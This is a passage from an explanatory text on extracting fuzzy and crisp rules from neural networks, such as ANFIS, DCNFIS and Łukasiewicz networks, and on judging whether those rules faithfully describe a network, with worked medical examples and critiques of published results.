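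Kolman and Margaliot knew that their rule base could become unreadable, so their book on the method, *Knowledge-based neurocomputing* (2008), includes a systematic procedure for removing and simplifying rules. In the example, dropping the second hidden unit leaves two rules, "If h₁ is high, then risk is 80" and "If h₁ is low, then risk is 0", and changes the patient's score from 59 to 60. The simpler rules are no longer exact, but because h₂ lies between 0 and 1, the error is at most 10 points for any patient. Fitting a surrogate to a sample of patients doesn't guarantee a limit on its error for new patients.

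### Does this open the black box?

These proofs don't show that rewriting a network as rules stops it from being a black box. In the 1997 translation, every input weight becomes a condition, so a layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each becomes 100 rules with 10,000 conditions in total. Mantas and colleagues describe exact methods as offering the same complexity, the same accuracy and the "same comprehension, but with other words".

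If a network and a set of fuzzy rules are the same function, the rules can be as hard to follow as the network. Duch wrote that in fuzzy systems generally, large sets of rules are often as opaque as any black-box neural network. The if-then form makes a model easier to understand when there are few rules, each with few conditions, about things that have names.

Extra layers make the last of these requirements harder to meet. The second hidden layer takes its inputs from the first, so its rules have conditions such as "the output of unit 17 is greater than about 1.3". Replacing these with conditions on the patient's findings makes the number of rules explode, as in DeepRED. *NN2Rules* (2022), which turns a network into a list of crisp rules, has the same problem, because a unit with p inputs, each described by n rules, can require nᵖ combinations. It orders the conditions to avoid checking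 most combinations, but the list can still be long.

There is still a good case for exact translation. Benítez and colleagues showed that a large class of networks can be written exactly as fuzzy rules, although critics had treated networks and rule systems as different in kind. Their rules also correspond to the network's hidden units, whereas a surrogate can reach the same answers through a different computation. Exact translation also provides an automatic way to get rules from data, by training a network and then translating it.

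Kolman and Margaliot stress that fuzzy rules can also be translated into a network. A doctor who believes that a fever above 39 °C and an oxygen saturation below 92% both point to pneumonia could write this as a rule and convert it to weights of 1.1 and 0.55. The network would then start from medical knowledge instead of random numbers, and training would refine the weights. Training might move them far from the original rule, but the doctor could translate them back into a rule and compare the two.

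The translation is most convincing for small problems where each input has a clear meaning, unlike the individual pixels of an X-ray. Kolman and Margaliot's *Knowledge Extraction from Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2005) applied the translation to a network that recognises digits on an LED display, where each segment is either lit or dark, and reported a symbolic and comprehensible description of what the network had learned.

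### Which networks it covers

The 1997 proof requires logistic units or something close to them. It also covers the hyperbolic tangent, a common activation in older networks, because this is a scaled and shifted logistic function, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. The all-permutations rule base covers a somewhat different range of models. *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines* extends it to some support vector machines, classifiers whose decisions depend on a subset of the training cases. The number of rules then depends on the size of that subset.

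The interactive or has no counterpart for ReLU. Suppose two inputs contribute −1 and 2 to a unit. ReLU gives 0 and 2 when applied to each contribution, and 1 when applied to their sum. If the contributions are −5 and 2, ReLU again gives 0 and 2 separately, but 0 for the sum. No operation on the separate values can produce both results, because ReLU turns every negative contribution into 0. The proof also fails for GELU and SiLU, which many language models use. These functions dip below 0 before they rise, so two different totals can give the same output.

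Other exact translations are possible for ReLU. If the inputs stay within known limits, each hidden output has a maximum, and dividing the output by that maximum gives a degree between 0 and 1. The arithmetic of the all-permutations table then works as before, and the number of rules still doubles with each hidden unit. If there are few enough linear regions to list, each can instead become a crisp rule, as in the earlier table of seven regions. Fuzzy systems are also universal approximators, so with enough rules they can approximate any continuous function on a limited range as closely as desired. This doesn't guarantee an exact match or a manageable number of rules.

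Convolutional layers pose no new problem in principle, but a unit that takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 positions with 64 channels would need a rule with 576 conditions. Transformers, the usual design for language models, are harder to rewrite because their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input. The weight given to one word therefore changes with the other words, which a rule with fixed thresholds for each input can't express.

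The last step of a diagnostic network is often a logistic unit, even if everything before it uses ReLU. A logistic unit always translates exactly into a single fuzzy rule. For a network such as DenseNet121, the rule for one disease would have 1,024 conditions about unnamed features. For the concept bottleneck, the rule has three conditions, which concern consolidation, fluid and an enlarged heart. The first chest patient satisfies them to degrees 0.77, 0.83 and 0.45, and pooling these with 0.05 for the bias gives the same 40% probability of pneumonia as the network.

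## Can a network be trained so that it is a set of fuzzy rules?

Converting an ordinary network into rules produces long and awkward ones because nobody designed its units for people to read. Another approach is to give every unit a role in a fuzzy rule before training the network on data as usual. The rules are then the model itself, so they are mechanistically faithful by design, but they may still be too long to read or too inaccurate to use.

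### ANFIS, layer by layer

Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, described the best-known design of this kind, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system. It lays out a set of Takagi-Sugeno-Kang rules as a network with five layers. Take the earlier patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C and a saturation of 90%, and these two rules:

- If temperature is high and saturation is low, then risk is 60 + 5 × (96 − saturation).
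- If temperature is not high and saturation is not low, then risk is 10.

| Layer | Computes | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | membership degrees | high 0.5, not high 0.5, low 0.75, not low 0.25 |
| 2 | firing strength of each rule | 0.375 and 0.125 |
| 3 | each rule's share of the total firing strength | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 4 | share × conclusion | 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |
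| 5 | sum | 70 |

In ANFIS, the designer fixes the connections between units so that each unit in layer 2 only multiplies the degrees to which one rule's conditions are met. Training adjusts only the parameters of the membership functions in layer 1 and the coefficients of the rules' conclusions in layer 4, so a person can read the rules from these parameters.

Jang's hybrid training procedure uses least squares to find the coefficients and gradient descent to adjust the membership functions. While the membership functions are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so least squares can find the best coefficients for all the training patients together. For this patient, the output is 0.75 × (a + 6b) + 0.25 × c, where a, b and c are currently 60, 5 and 10. If the right answer were 80, gradient descent would lower the start of "high temperature", because moving it from 37.5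 °C to 37.3 °C raises the output from 70 to 72.6.

This suits a doctor who wants to write the first version of the rules and let data refine them, which was one of Jang's aims. But training can change what the words in the rules mean. A rule may still contain "high temperature" after training has moved the start of the set to 36.5 °C, and only someone who looks at the membership function would notice.

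### Why many inputs cause trouble

The full grid of 59,049 rules for ten inputs with three labels each would be hard to train as well as to read. In ANFIS, each rule's conclusion would have eleven coefficients, one per input plus a constant, so training would have to set about 650,000 numbers. The pneumonia project had 9,847 training patients. Even if each patient best fitted a different rule, 49,202 rules would be left without a best-fitting patient, and there would be little data to determine their conclusions.

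Designers can avoid the grid by choosing the number of rules themselves and giving each rule its own membership functions, but "high temperature" may then start at 37.5 °C in one rule and at 38.4 °C in another. Each rule also still has a condition for every input, and the product of many degrees is close to zero even when every condition fits well. A hundred conditions that each hold to degree 0.9 give a firing strength of 0.00003. With 2,048 conditions, a plausible number of features for a large image network, the result is about 10⁻⁹⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to 0, so layer 3 would divide zero by zero.

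Small firing strengths slow training even before they cause numerical errors. A rule's firing strength is the product of the degrees to which its conditions are met, so a change in one degree is multiplied by the product of all the others. If that product is tiny, changing the membership function has almost no effect on the output, and gradient descent barely adjusts the function.

### Fuzzy rules behind an image network

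In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) used logarithms to avoid the vanishing products. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and 2,048 times the logarithm of 0.9 is about −216, which a computer handles easily. They kept the part of a convolutional network that turns an image into a list of features and replaced the last layers with a modified ANFIS. Gradient descent can then train the whole network at once.

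The modified ANFIS has one rule per class, and each rule has a bell-shaped condition for every feature. For class i, the network computes

score = log firing strength + (W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the features and the W's and b belong to the rule's conclusion. It then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1.

Standard ANFIS multiplies the firing strength by the conclusion. Yeganejou and colleagues' version takes the logarithm of the firing strength only, so it can rank the classes differently. They expected the same ranking because taking logarithms preserves order, but that would require taking the logarithm of the whole product. If one rule fires at 0.5 with a conclusion of 1, and another fires at 0.1 with a conclusion of 3, multiplication gives 0.5 and 0.3, so the first rule wins. The new formula gives 0.31 and 0.70, so the second rule wins even though the image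 fits its conditions much less well.

The accuracy figures are good. The table compares the design with the ordinary networks on which the researchers built it.

| Images | Base network | Ordinary version | With fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | ResNet | 94.64% | 94.40% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Wide ResNet | 96.62% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | Wide ResNet | 78.50% | 77.53% |
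| ImageNet (1,000 kinds), only the last stage trained | Xception | 75.99% | 77.62% |
| ImageNet, whole network trained | Xception | 67.92% | 75.18% |

On the smaller datasets, only two of the differences were statistically significant, and both favoured the ordinary network by less than one percentage point. The large gain on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained Xception without dropout, which had no version for their fuzzy rules. Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random units during training to stop a network from memorising its examples. Trained this way, Xception reached over 99% on its training images, a sign of memorising, and scored lower on new ones than in its original publication. Overall, the results suggest that fuzzy rules can replace the last stage of an image network with little or no loss of accuracy.

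They don't make the network readable, however. A rule in this network has the form "If feature 1 is about 0.8 and feature 2 is about 0.1 and …, then the image shows a sandal", with no names for the features. Even the numbers in the conditions are partly arbitrary. If a condition's curve has its peak at μ and its narrowness is β, then

−½β(x − μ)² + Wx = −½β(x − μ − W/β)² + a constant

Replacing a curve that peaks at 2 with one that peaks at 3 therefore leaves every image's probabilities unchanged, provided the conclusion changes to match.

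Yeganejou and colleagues illustrated each rule with an image instead of putting it into words. From the training images that fit the rule best, they chose the most central one and used its saliency map to represent the whole class. For dresses, the map emphasised a long vertical line from the armpit to the hip. They made the maps with guided backpropagation, which had scored highest on the measures they used to choose a method. But in Adebayo and colleagues' test, this method's maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised, so the maps may reflect the outlines in the picture more than the rules.

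One image also can't represent a varied class. The network correctly classified 31 of 32 sleeveless tops that the researchers picked from the class "T-shirt/top", although the tops looked little like the T-shirt that represented the class. A single rule for pneumonia would have the same problem if the disease looked different in children and adults.

The maps did help the researchers find a fault. Those for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots contained the faint shape of a long-sleeved top. The researchers traced it to a common preparation step that subtracts the dataset's average image from every picture. The average resembles a top because most of the clothes in this dataset are tops. Leaving out the step raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The fuzzy rules may not have been needed to find the fault, since the subtraction had put the shape into the input and a saliency map of an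 ordinary network could also have revealed it.

### Learning a few short rules

Rules on named measurements are easier to read if each rule uses only a few measurements. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) introduced the Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner (FRR), in which the user sets the maximum number of rules and conditions per rule in advance. The main test allowed up to 15 rules with up to three conditions each.

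Every numerical measurement has the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and all rules share them. Their limits come from the distribution of the data. "High", for example, starts at the 40th percentile and is fully true at the 60th. Gradient descent could adjust these limits too, but the researchers kept them fixed because training might produce sets that no longer match their labels, as described above for ANFIS.

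For each rule, the network then selects one label per measurement, selects a measurement for each of the rule's three places, and finally keeps or drops each condition. With eight measurements, there are 1,788 possible antecedents of one to three conditions. A rule's firing strength is the product of the degrees to which its chosen conditions hold, scaled by the weights of the choices. In the standard version, the answer comes from the single rule with the highest product of firing strength and score.

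Gradient descent has difficulty learning which label a rule should use, because a small change in the weights often leaves the choice unchanged. If the weights for "low", "medium" and "high" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the rule uses "high", and it still does if the weight for "medium" rises to 0.31. FRR rescales the weights so that they always add up to 1. If "high" leads to wrong answers, training lowers its weight, the other two rise, and eventually one of them may replace it.

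Vanishing products remain a problem even with three conditions. If one condition has degree 0, the rule fires at 0 whatever the others are, so training gets no signal about them. The researchers therefore added a small fraction of the sum of the conditions' degrees to the product during training, and reduced this fraction to zero by the end to leave ordinary rules. In one comparison, this raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 76.9%.

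For a well-known diabetes dataset, the network produced six rules. One predicts diabetes if the glucose level is high, and another predicts no diabetes if body mass index is low. A doctor can read all six in under a minute. But someone with high glucose and a low body mass index satisfies both of these rules, so the prediction depends on the rules' weights and scores, which the published list does not include.

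Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues report tests on 40 datasets, although their tables list 39. Some are medical, while others concern wine or radar signals. These are the averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules from a genetic search | 70.46% | 7 | 2.2 |
| FRR, one rule decides | 76.90% | 14 | 1.9 |
| FRR, all rules add up | 78.00% | 50 | 1.9 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 80.67% | 40 | 5.8 |
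| Linear model | 82.22% | – | – |
| Ordinary neural network | 82.84% | – | – |
| Random forest (many trees) | 85.87% | – | – |

The paper's main table gives 32 rules for the third row, but its detailed results show that the 32-rule version reached only 77.36%.

FRR clearly improved on the genetic search, the usual way to find such rules. But an ordinary decision tree was almost four points more accurate than FRR's 14 rules, and a linear model, which gives each measurement a single weight, was more than five points more accurate. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that FRR performs better than other explainable classifiers. FRR's advantage over the tree is that its rule sets are much shorter.

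The researchers also trained an ordinary network on only the degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", and it averaged 83.32%, slightly more than the network trained on the measurements themselves. This suggests that the three coarse labels did little to limit the rules, although the researchers suspected otherwise. The labels had kept nearly all the useful information, so the loss must come mostly from the restriction to short rules or from the difficulty of finding good ones.

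Averages over wine and radar signals don't tell a hospital much, so the next table gives the results for four medical datasets.

| Dataset | FRR, one rule decides | FRR, all rules add up | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 270 patients | 81.85% | 86.29% | 73.70% | 83.70% |
| Diabetes, 768 people | 73.25% | 72.59% | 71.95% | 77.66% |
| Breast tumours, 569 cases | 92.11% | 94.91% | 94.04% | 97.54% |
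| Six skin diseases, 358 patients | 74.17% | 78.05% | 94.72% | 95.56% |

For heart disease, the fuzzy rules did as well as any other method in the comparison. For skin diseases, they were about 20 points worse than a decision tree, which would rule them out. The network that received only the fuzzy labels scored 96.11% on the skin diseases, so the loss of accuracy again came from the short rules rather than the labels. This loss varies a great deal between diseases, and a hospital would have to measure it for each one.

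### Units that compute "and", "or" and "not"

ANFIS and FRR need special units that multiply. A third approach, which dates back to the 1990s, keeps the ordinary weighted sum and restricts the weights so that each unit is a logical connective. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Carlos Leandro, September 2026) develops this approach. It uses Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, which has degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and an activation that sets any total below 0 to 0 and any total above 1 to 1.

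Suppose that a unit has two inputs, x and y, with weights of +1 and +1 and a bias of −1. Its output is

max(0, x + y − 1)

which is "x and y" in Łukasiewicz logic. With a bias of 0, the same unit outputs min(1, x + y), which is "x or y". A single input with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 gives 1 − x, or "not x". More generally, if p inputs have a weight of +1 and n have a weight of −1, a bias of 1 − p joins them all with "and", and a bias of n joins them with "or". The inputs with a weight of −1 appear in the formula with a "not".

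If every unit meets these conditions, the network is a formula and can be read without approximation. The connectives are standard ones in logic, so the interactive "or" that Benítez and colleagues needed for logistic units is not needed here. But these connectives are strict. The patient whose temperature is high to degree 0.5 and whose saturation is low to degree 0.75 satisfies both conditions to degree 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the product and 0.5 for the minimum. Ten conditions that each hold to degree 0.9 are jointly satisfied to degree 0.

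The hard part is training, because gradient descent produces weights like 0.63, and these have to end up as −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compared three methods:

- A fast method called Levenberg–Marquardt, applied to networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The weights usually settle near whole numbers, but not always.
- Straight-through estimation, which always computes with rounded weights while training adjusts the unrounded ones. Anything between −⅓ and ⅓ counts as 0.
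- Proximal regularisation, which penalises large weights and adds a second penalty proportional to w²(1 − w²). This is 0 when w is −1, 0 or 1, and largest when w is about 0.71 or −0.71.

The shortcuts also create "and" and "or" units, however deep the network is. Where a shortcut rejoins the main path, a unit adds two inputs with weights of +1, so it is automatically an "and" if its bias is −1 and an "or" if its bias is 0. But one of the inputs comes from the layer that the shortcut skipped. If that layer has no readable formula, the result is only half readable, like "something, and the patient has a fever".

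### One patient, step by step

Leandro's main medical example is a formula for heart disease from the records of the Cleveland Clinic. It uses five of 22 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: resting blood pressure (p), a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise called ST depression (s), the number of major vessels that are more than half blocked (v), the highest heart rate reached (h), and whether the patient has the "asymptomatic" type of chest pain (c). In words, it is:

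Disease = not (p is low and s is low and v is low) and not (h is high and v is low and c is absent)

"Low" here means 1 minus the value. In arithmetic, the first bracket is max(0, 1 − p − s − v), the second is max(0, h − v − c), and the output is max(0, 1 − first − second). One test patient had a blood pressure of 0.27, no ST depression, no blocked vessels, a heart rate of 0.79 and a different type of chest pain.

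| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First bracket: signs of low risk | 1 − 0.27 − 0 − 0 | 0.73 |
| Second bracket: the heart copes well with exercise | 0.79 − 0 − 0 | 0.79 |
| Disease | max(0, 1 − 0.73 − 0.79) | 0 |

An output above 0.5 counts as disease, so the network correctly classifies this patient as healthy. A doctor could also work out by hand what would change the answer. If v were 0.33 instead of 0, the brackets would fall to 0.40 and 0.46 and the output would be 0.14, which still counts as healthy. If v were 0.67, they would fall to 0.06 and 0.12 and the output would be 0.82, which counts as disease.

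Because the formula is so short, readers can also see that it treats "asymptomatic" patients as more likely to have heart disease, which seems backwards. Leandro lists this as an established predictor. The reason may be that doctors send people without typical chest pain for heart tests only if something else looks wrong. If so, the formula would mislead a clinic that screened healthy people, much as the asthma rule would have misled a hospital deciding whom to admit.

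### Is the heart formula typical?

Leandro reports that the formula was 85.0% accurate on the test patients, detecting 87.5% of those with disease and correctly clearing 83.3% of those without. The paper lists 61 test patients, 24 diseased and 37 healthy, but no whole number out of 37 gives 83.3%. All three percentages fit 60 patients: 51 of 60, 21 of 24 and 30 of 36. The one-patient difference hardly matters, but the group is so small that the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%.

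A bigger concern is that the three training methods had mean accuracies of 57.0%, 60.7% and 60.0% over ten trials on the same heart data. A typical network from this study was therefore about as accurate as calling all 60 patients healthy, which would be right for 36 of them, or 60%. By contrast, the linear model in Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues' comparison scored 83.70% on the heart dataset used there.

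The 85.0% formula supposedly came from a trial of the proximal method. But the paper reports that all ten proximal trials scored 60.0% and that the method had collapsed into giving everyone the same answer, apparently because the penalty on large weights had removed the useful ones. The formula therefore presumably came from another run, and the paper doesn't report how many runs there were. The formula could still be good, and anyone can check it on new patients. But it is the best result of an unknown number of attempts, and a hospital that trained such a network once should expect a much worse result.

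### A missing clause

Leandro's other main example can be checked completely, because the true rule is known. MONK-3 is an artificial problem about robots that Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, used to compare learning programs. Each robot has six properties, such as its body shape and the colour of its jacket, and there are 432 possible robots. A robot belongs to the class if

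(its jacket is green and it holds a sword) or (its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal)

The network's formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", was 97.2% accurate. It doesn't name the shape or colour, but the accuracy fits an octagonal body and a blue jacket. If those are the values, the formula is the second half of the true rule and leaves out the half about green jackets and swords.

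The missing clause exactly explains the remaining 2.8% error. It matters only for robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, because the second half of the rule already covers robots with green jackets and other body shapes. Such a robot can have any of three head shapes, can smile or not, and can wear a tie or not, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 robots, or 2.8% of the 432 in the test set. Leandro instead attributes the error to noise, meaning wrong labels that the creators of the problem added on purpose. But Thrun and colleagues put noise only in the training set, where 6 of 122 robots had the wrong label, and all the labels in the test set are correct.

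So the network had missed a small group entirely, and its formula didn't show this even though it described the network exactly. The same could happen with a rare form of a disease. A doctor who knows about the rare form might notice that it is missing from the formula, but other doctors would see only a short, sensible rule.

The clause could be learned despite the noise. One program in the 1991 comparison filtered out suspicious training examples before learning its final rules. It recovered both halves of the rule from the same 122 robots and classified all 432 correctly. Another program found the same half as Leandro's network and also scored 97.2%.

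## Do extracted rules capture what the network computes?

In a network like ANFIS, the fuzzy rules compute the answer. Rules extracted from a trained network only approximate it, and researchers usually judge them by their fidelity, which is how often they give the same output as the network. Low fidelity shows that the extraction failed, but a rule can have high fidelity without containing any information about how the network recognises a disease.

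### A rule with 97% fidelity that misses every case

Suppose a network screens 1,000 patients and flags 30 as ill. The rule "every patient is healthy" agrees with the network on the other 970, so its fidelity is 97%. But it misses all 30 flagged patients, whose results a doctor would most want to understand.

Counting agreement separately for each class exposes the problem at once, since the rule matches the network on 100% of the unflagged patients and 0% of the flagged ones. Cohen's kappa is a single number that corrects for agreement by chance:

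kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the network and the rule would agree if their classifications were unrelated but each still flagged its actual share of patients. The network classifies 97% of patients as healthy and the rule classifies 100% as healthy, so chance agreement is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97. The observed agreement is also 0.97, so kappa is 0, meaning the two agree no more often than they would by chance. The table adds two other invented rule sets for the same network.

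| Rule set | Patients it flags | Agreement on the 30 flagged | Agreement on the other 970 | Fidelity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is healthy | 0 | 0% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Cautious rules | 40, including 20 of the 30 | 67% | 97.9% | 97% | 0.56 |
| Broad rules | 80, including all 30 | 100% | 94.8% | 95% | 0.52 |

The useless rule and the cautious rules have the same fidelity, and the broad rules have the lowest, although they cover every flagged patient. Kappa distinguishes the useless rule from the others, but it is nearly the same for the broad rules and the cautious rules, even though the cautious rules miss a third of the flagged patients. For a rare disease, agreement on each class is more informative than fidelity or kappa.

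### Two rules for a thousand genes

Aghaeipoor and colleagues tested their method, which builds fuzzy rules from attributions, on six tasks. One task was to predict the histological subtype of breast tumours, which describes how the tissue looks under a microscope, from 1,004 measurements of gene activity, and the classes were very unequal in size. The method produced an average of 2 rules with integrated gradients and 2.5 with the gradient-based version of SHAP. These rule sets had the highest fidelity of all the fuzzy versions but a poor AUC.

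The researchers doubted that so few rules could cover all the subtypes, and they warned that the high fidelity was unreliable. Combining the three attribution methods produced more rules and better results across the classes. They advised reading fidelity together with measures of accuracy.

A poor AUC can be a sign that the rules describe the network badly, but it is indirect evidence because it compares the rules with the recorded subtype, not with the network. If the network itself nearly always predicted the common subtype, two rules could describe it well, and the rules and the network would both have a poor AUC. If the network recognised the rare subtype and the rules didn't, the rules would be a bad description. Measuring how often the rules agree with the network on each subtype would distinguish these cases. The researchers had trained their networks with a weighted loss, which probably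 penalised mistakes on rare subtypes more heavily, so it seems more likely that the rules had left out something the network could do.

### No significant difference

Aghaeipoor and colleagues also compared the methods across all six datasets with Friedman's test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They found no significant difference in accuracy or fidelity at a lenient threshold of 0.1, and concluded that the rules were statistically as accurate as the networks and that all the methods preserved fidelity equally.

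The test doesn't support that conclusion, because six datasets are too few to rule out a real difference. Under the sign test, a simpler test for two methods, if the network beat the rules on five of the six datasets, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance would be 14/64, or about 22%, so the difference would not be significant. One method would have to win on all six for the difference to be significant. Ranks also discard the size of each gap, so a loss of ten percentage points counts the same as a loss of a tenth of a point. To show that two methods are equally good, researchers need to choose a margin in advance, say two points, and show that the true gap is very probably smaller.

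The test could detect a large difference, however. The number of rules varied significantly between methods, and in a follow-up comparison, four of the five fuzzy versions used significantly fewer rules than ECLAIRE, which extracts crisp rules layer by layer. The evidence that the fuzzy rule sets are shorter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are equally faithful.

### Right where the network is wrong

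On the artificial XOR task, Aghaeipoor and colleagues tested the network and the fuzzy rules with two adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. One attack follows the network's gradient, and the other estimates a harmful direction by trying random changes. The rules lost less accuracy than the network under both attacks, which the researchers considered an advantage of the rules.

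That is a fair judgement if the rules will replace the network, and the researchers do present them as models that people could use on their own. If the rules are meant to explain the network, the same result may be a fault. Suppose an attack reduces the network's accuracy to 60% and the rules' accuracy to 85%. The rules must then be right and the network wrong in at least 25% of all cases, so the rules' fidelity can be at most 75%.

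The attacks targeted the network, so it is also unsurprising that they did less damage to the rules. Attacking the rules themselves would be a better test of their robustness.

### Patients from another county

A hospital is more likely to encounter unfamiliar patients than deliberate attacks. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) tested how fidelity changes when patients are unfamiliar. They used the records of about 22,000 patients from hospitals in two Californian counties and a five-layer network that predicted whether a patient had been diagnosed with diabetes. They built explanations of the network from patients in one county and measured fidelity in both.

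| Explanation | Fidelity in the first county | Fidelity in the other county |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE (crisp rules) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| LIME, several local models combined | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP, several local models combined | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| ROPE, one crisp rule set | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| ROPE, several crisp rule sets | 0.84 | 0.78 |

MUSE, an existing method for imitating a whole model with if-then rules, produced rules that disagreed with the network on 21% of patients in the first county and 39% in the second. This is probably because some findings that go together in the first county do not in the second. For example, fever and heart rate may not rise together in patients on beta blockers.

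ROPE is the researchers' own method for finding explanations that hold under such changes. It tests each candidate rule by shifting a few of each patient's inputs by small amounts in several random ways. If the network's output differs from the rule's conclusion after any of these shifts, the rule counts as wrong for that patient. ROPE's single rule set had lower fidelity than MUSE's at first but higher fidelity in the other county.

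Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether ROPE recovers the rules a model uses. Using data about defendants on bail, they replaced the black box with a known rule set and built explanations from defendants in a different state. ROPE recovered an average of 6.2 of the known rules, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. Researchers can run this test only on a model whose workings they already know, but it comes much closer than fidelity to measuring mechanistic faithfulness.

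All the rules in this study were crisp. Aghaeipoor and colleagues tested their fuzzy rules by cross-validation, which splits one dataset into parts and tests on each in turn, so the test cases came from the same source as the training cases. Apart from the attacks on the XOR task, they ran no tests on altered or shifted data. Fuzzy rules might be slightly more robust to small shifts, because a rule's firing strength changes only a little when a patient's value moves just past a threshold, but they would not have this advantage if they used the wrong finding.

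### The part that fidelity leaves out

Even if fidelity stays the same on new data, the network may be less reliable there. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict Californian house prices, using data from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's output within that range, and nearly the same share for the richest 10%. But for the richest 10%, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 on the dataset's price scale, while the surrogate's rose only from 0.72 to 0.84, making the surrogate more accurate than the network. For the poorest 10%, the surrogate accounted for only 29% of the variation.

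In a second experiment, on medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output but missed whatever made the network better than a simple model. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, a linear model trained directly on the data for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%.

These were linear surrogates rather than rules, and the networks were small. But the same thing could happen with rules that capture the obvious effect of fever and miss a rare combination of findings. That combination may be the whole reason for using a network, yet missing it would hardly lower the rules' fidelity.

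### Checking a rule for every possible patient

All of these tests use a sample of cases. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* shows that deciding whether a given rule holds for every possible input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a false rule always has a counterexample that can be checked quickly, but finding one can take an extremely long time.

A single patient for whom the rule fails is enough to refute it. A computer can quickly confirm the failure if it is given the on-off pattern of the network's units for that patient, because the network is linear as long as the pattern stays the same. Finding the right pattern is hard because the number of possible patterns grows from at most 8 with three units to as many as about 10³⁰ with 100 units.

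The proof shows that there is probably no fast way to check every rule. It uses a well-known logic puzzle, in which one must decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable satisfies every condition on a list. For any such puzzle, one can build a network whose output can reach 1 if the puzzle has a solution and otherwise always stays below 1. Checking the rule "the output is always below 1" therefore settles whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking every rule would settle this quickly for all such puzzles, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

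The result applies to crisp rules with thresholds and to one reading of fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule such as "If temperature is high and saturation is low, then risk is high" has no definite truth value for a whole network, so the paper restates such rules as comparisons between two patients. If one patient has a temperature at least as high as another's and a saturation at least as low, that patient's risk score must be at least as high.

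This reading loses much of the original rule. It has no membership functions, so it makes no difference whether "high temperature" starts at 37 °C or 40 °C. A network that gives everyone the same score also passes every such test. The reading can also be too strict, because it requires two patients with the same temperature and saturation to get the same score even if their ages differ. The rule therefore fails for any network in which age matters. Comparing only patients whose other findings are the same would avoid this. Either version tests the direction of an effect but not the firing strengths that an extraction method computes.

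The paper also proves a limit on crisp rules whose conditions are thresholds or linear inequalities and whose conclusions are ranges for the network's output. A finite list of such rules can determine the output for every input only if the network always gives the same output. Wherever the output varies, a slightly different network could satisfy all the same rules. This limit matters less for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where the exact score is unimportant. It doesn't apply to rules with a formula in the conclusion, like the seven that reproduced the small ReLU network exactly.

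### What people can check in practice

Checking a rule can be hard in the worst case but still feasible for some networks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that people routinely solve large instances of problems that are hard in theory. Since the early 2000s, better algorithms and hardware have made leading programs for one common type of optimisation between a thousand and a million times faster. For a network with ten laboratory values and a few dozen units, such a program may well be able to prove that a rule holds or find a counterexample. It is much less likely to succeed for a large image network.

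If a full proof is out of reach, several partial checks remain:

- Limit the check to realistic patients, for example those with temperatures between 35 °C and 41 °C. This rules out many of the network's on-off patterns.
- Search for a counterexample. One is enough to refute a rule, although an unsuccessful search doesn't prove it.
- Draw patients at random. If a rule agrees with the network for 1,000 patients out of 1,000, one can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than about 0.3% of patients in the same population.
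- Measure fidelity separately for each rule, since a rule set with 97% fidelity overall may contain a rule that is right about the network only 60% of the time.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) shows how to estimate faithfulness from samples and how many cases this requires. For crisp rules, *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines fidelity at each leaf of a decision tree, which gives one figure per rule. Users of the tool can ask, for example, what would have to change in the tree's input for a patient to get a different result. The paper stresses that the answers apply to the black box only if the tree imitates it closely.

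A similar figure for fuzzy rules would be easy to compute by replacing the recorded diagnoses with the network's predictions in Aghaeipoor and colleagues' formula for a rule's confidence.

### Must an imperfect explanation be wrong?

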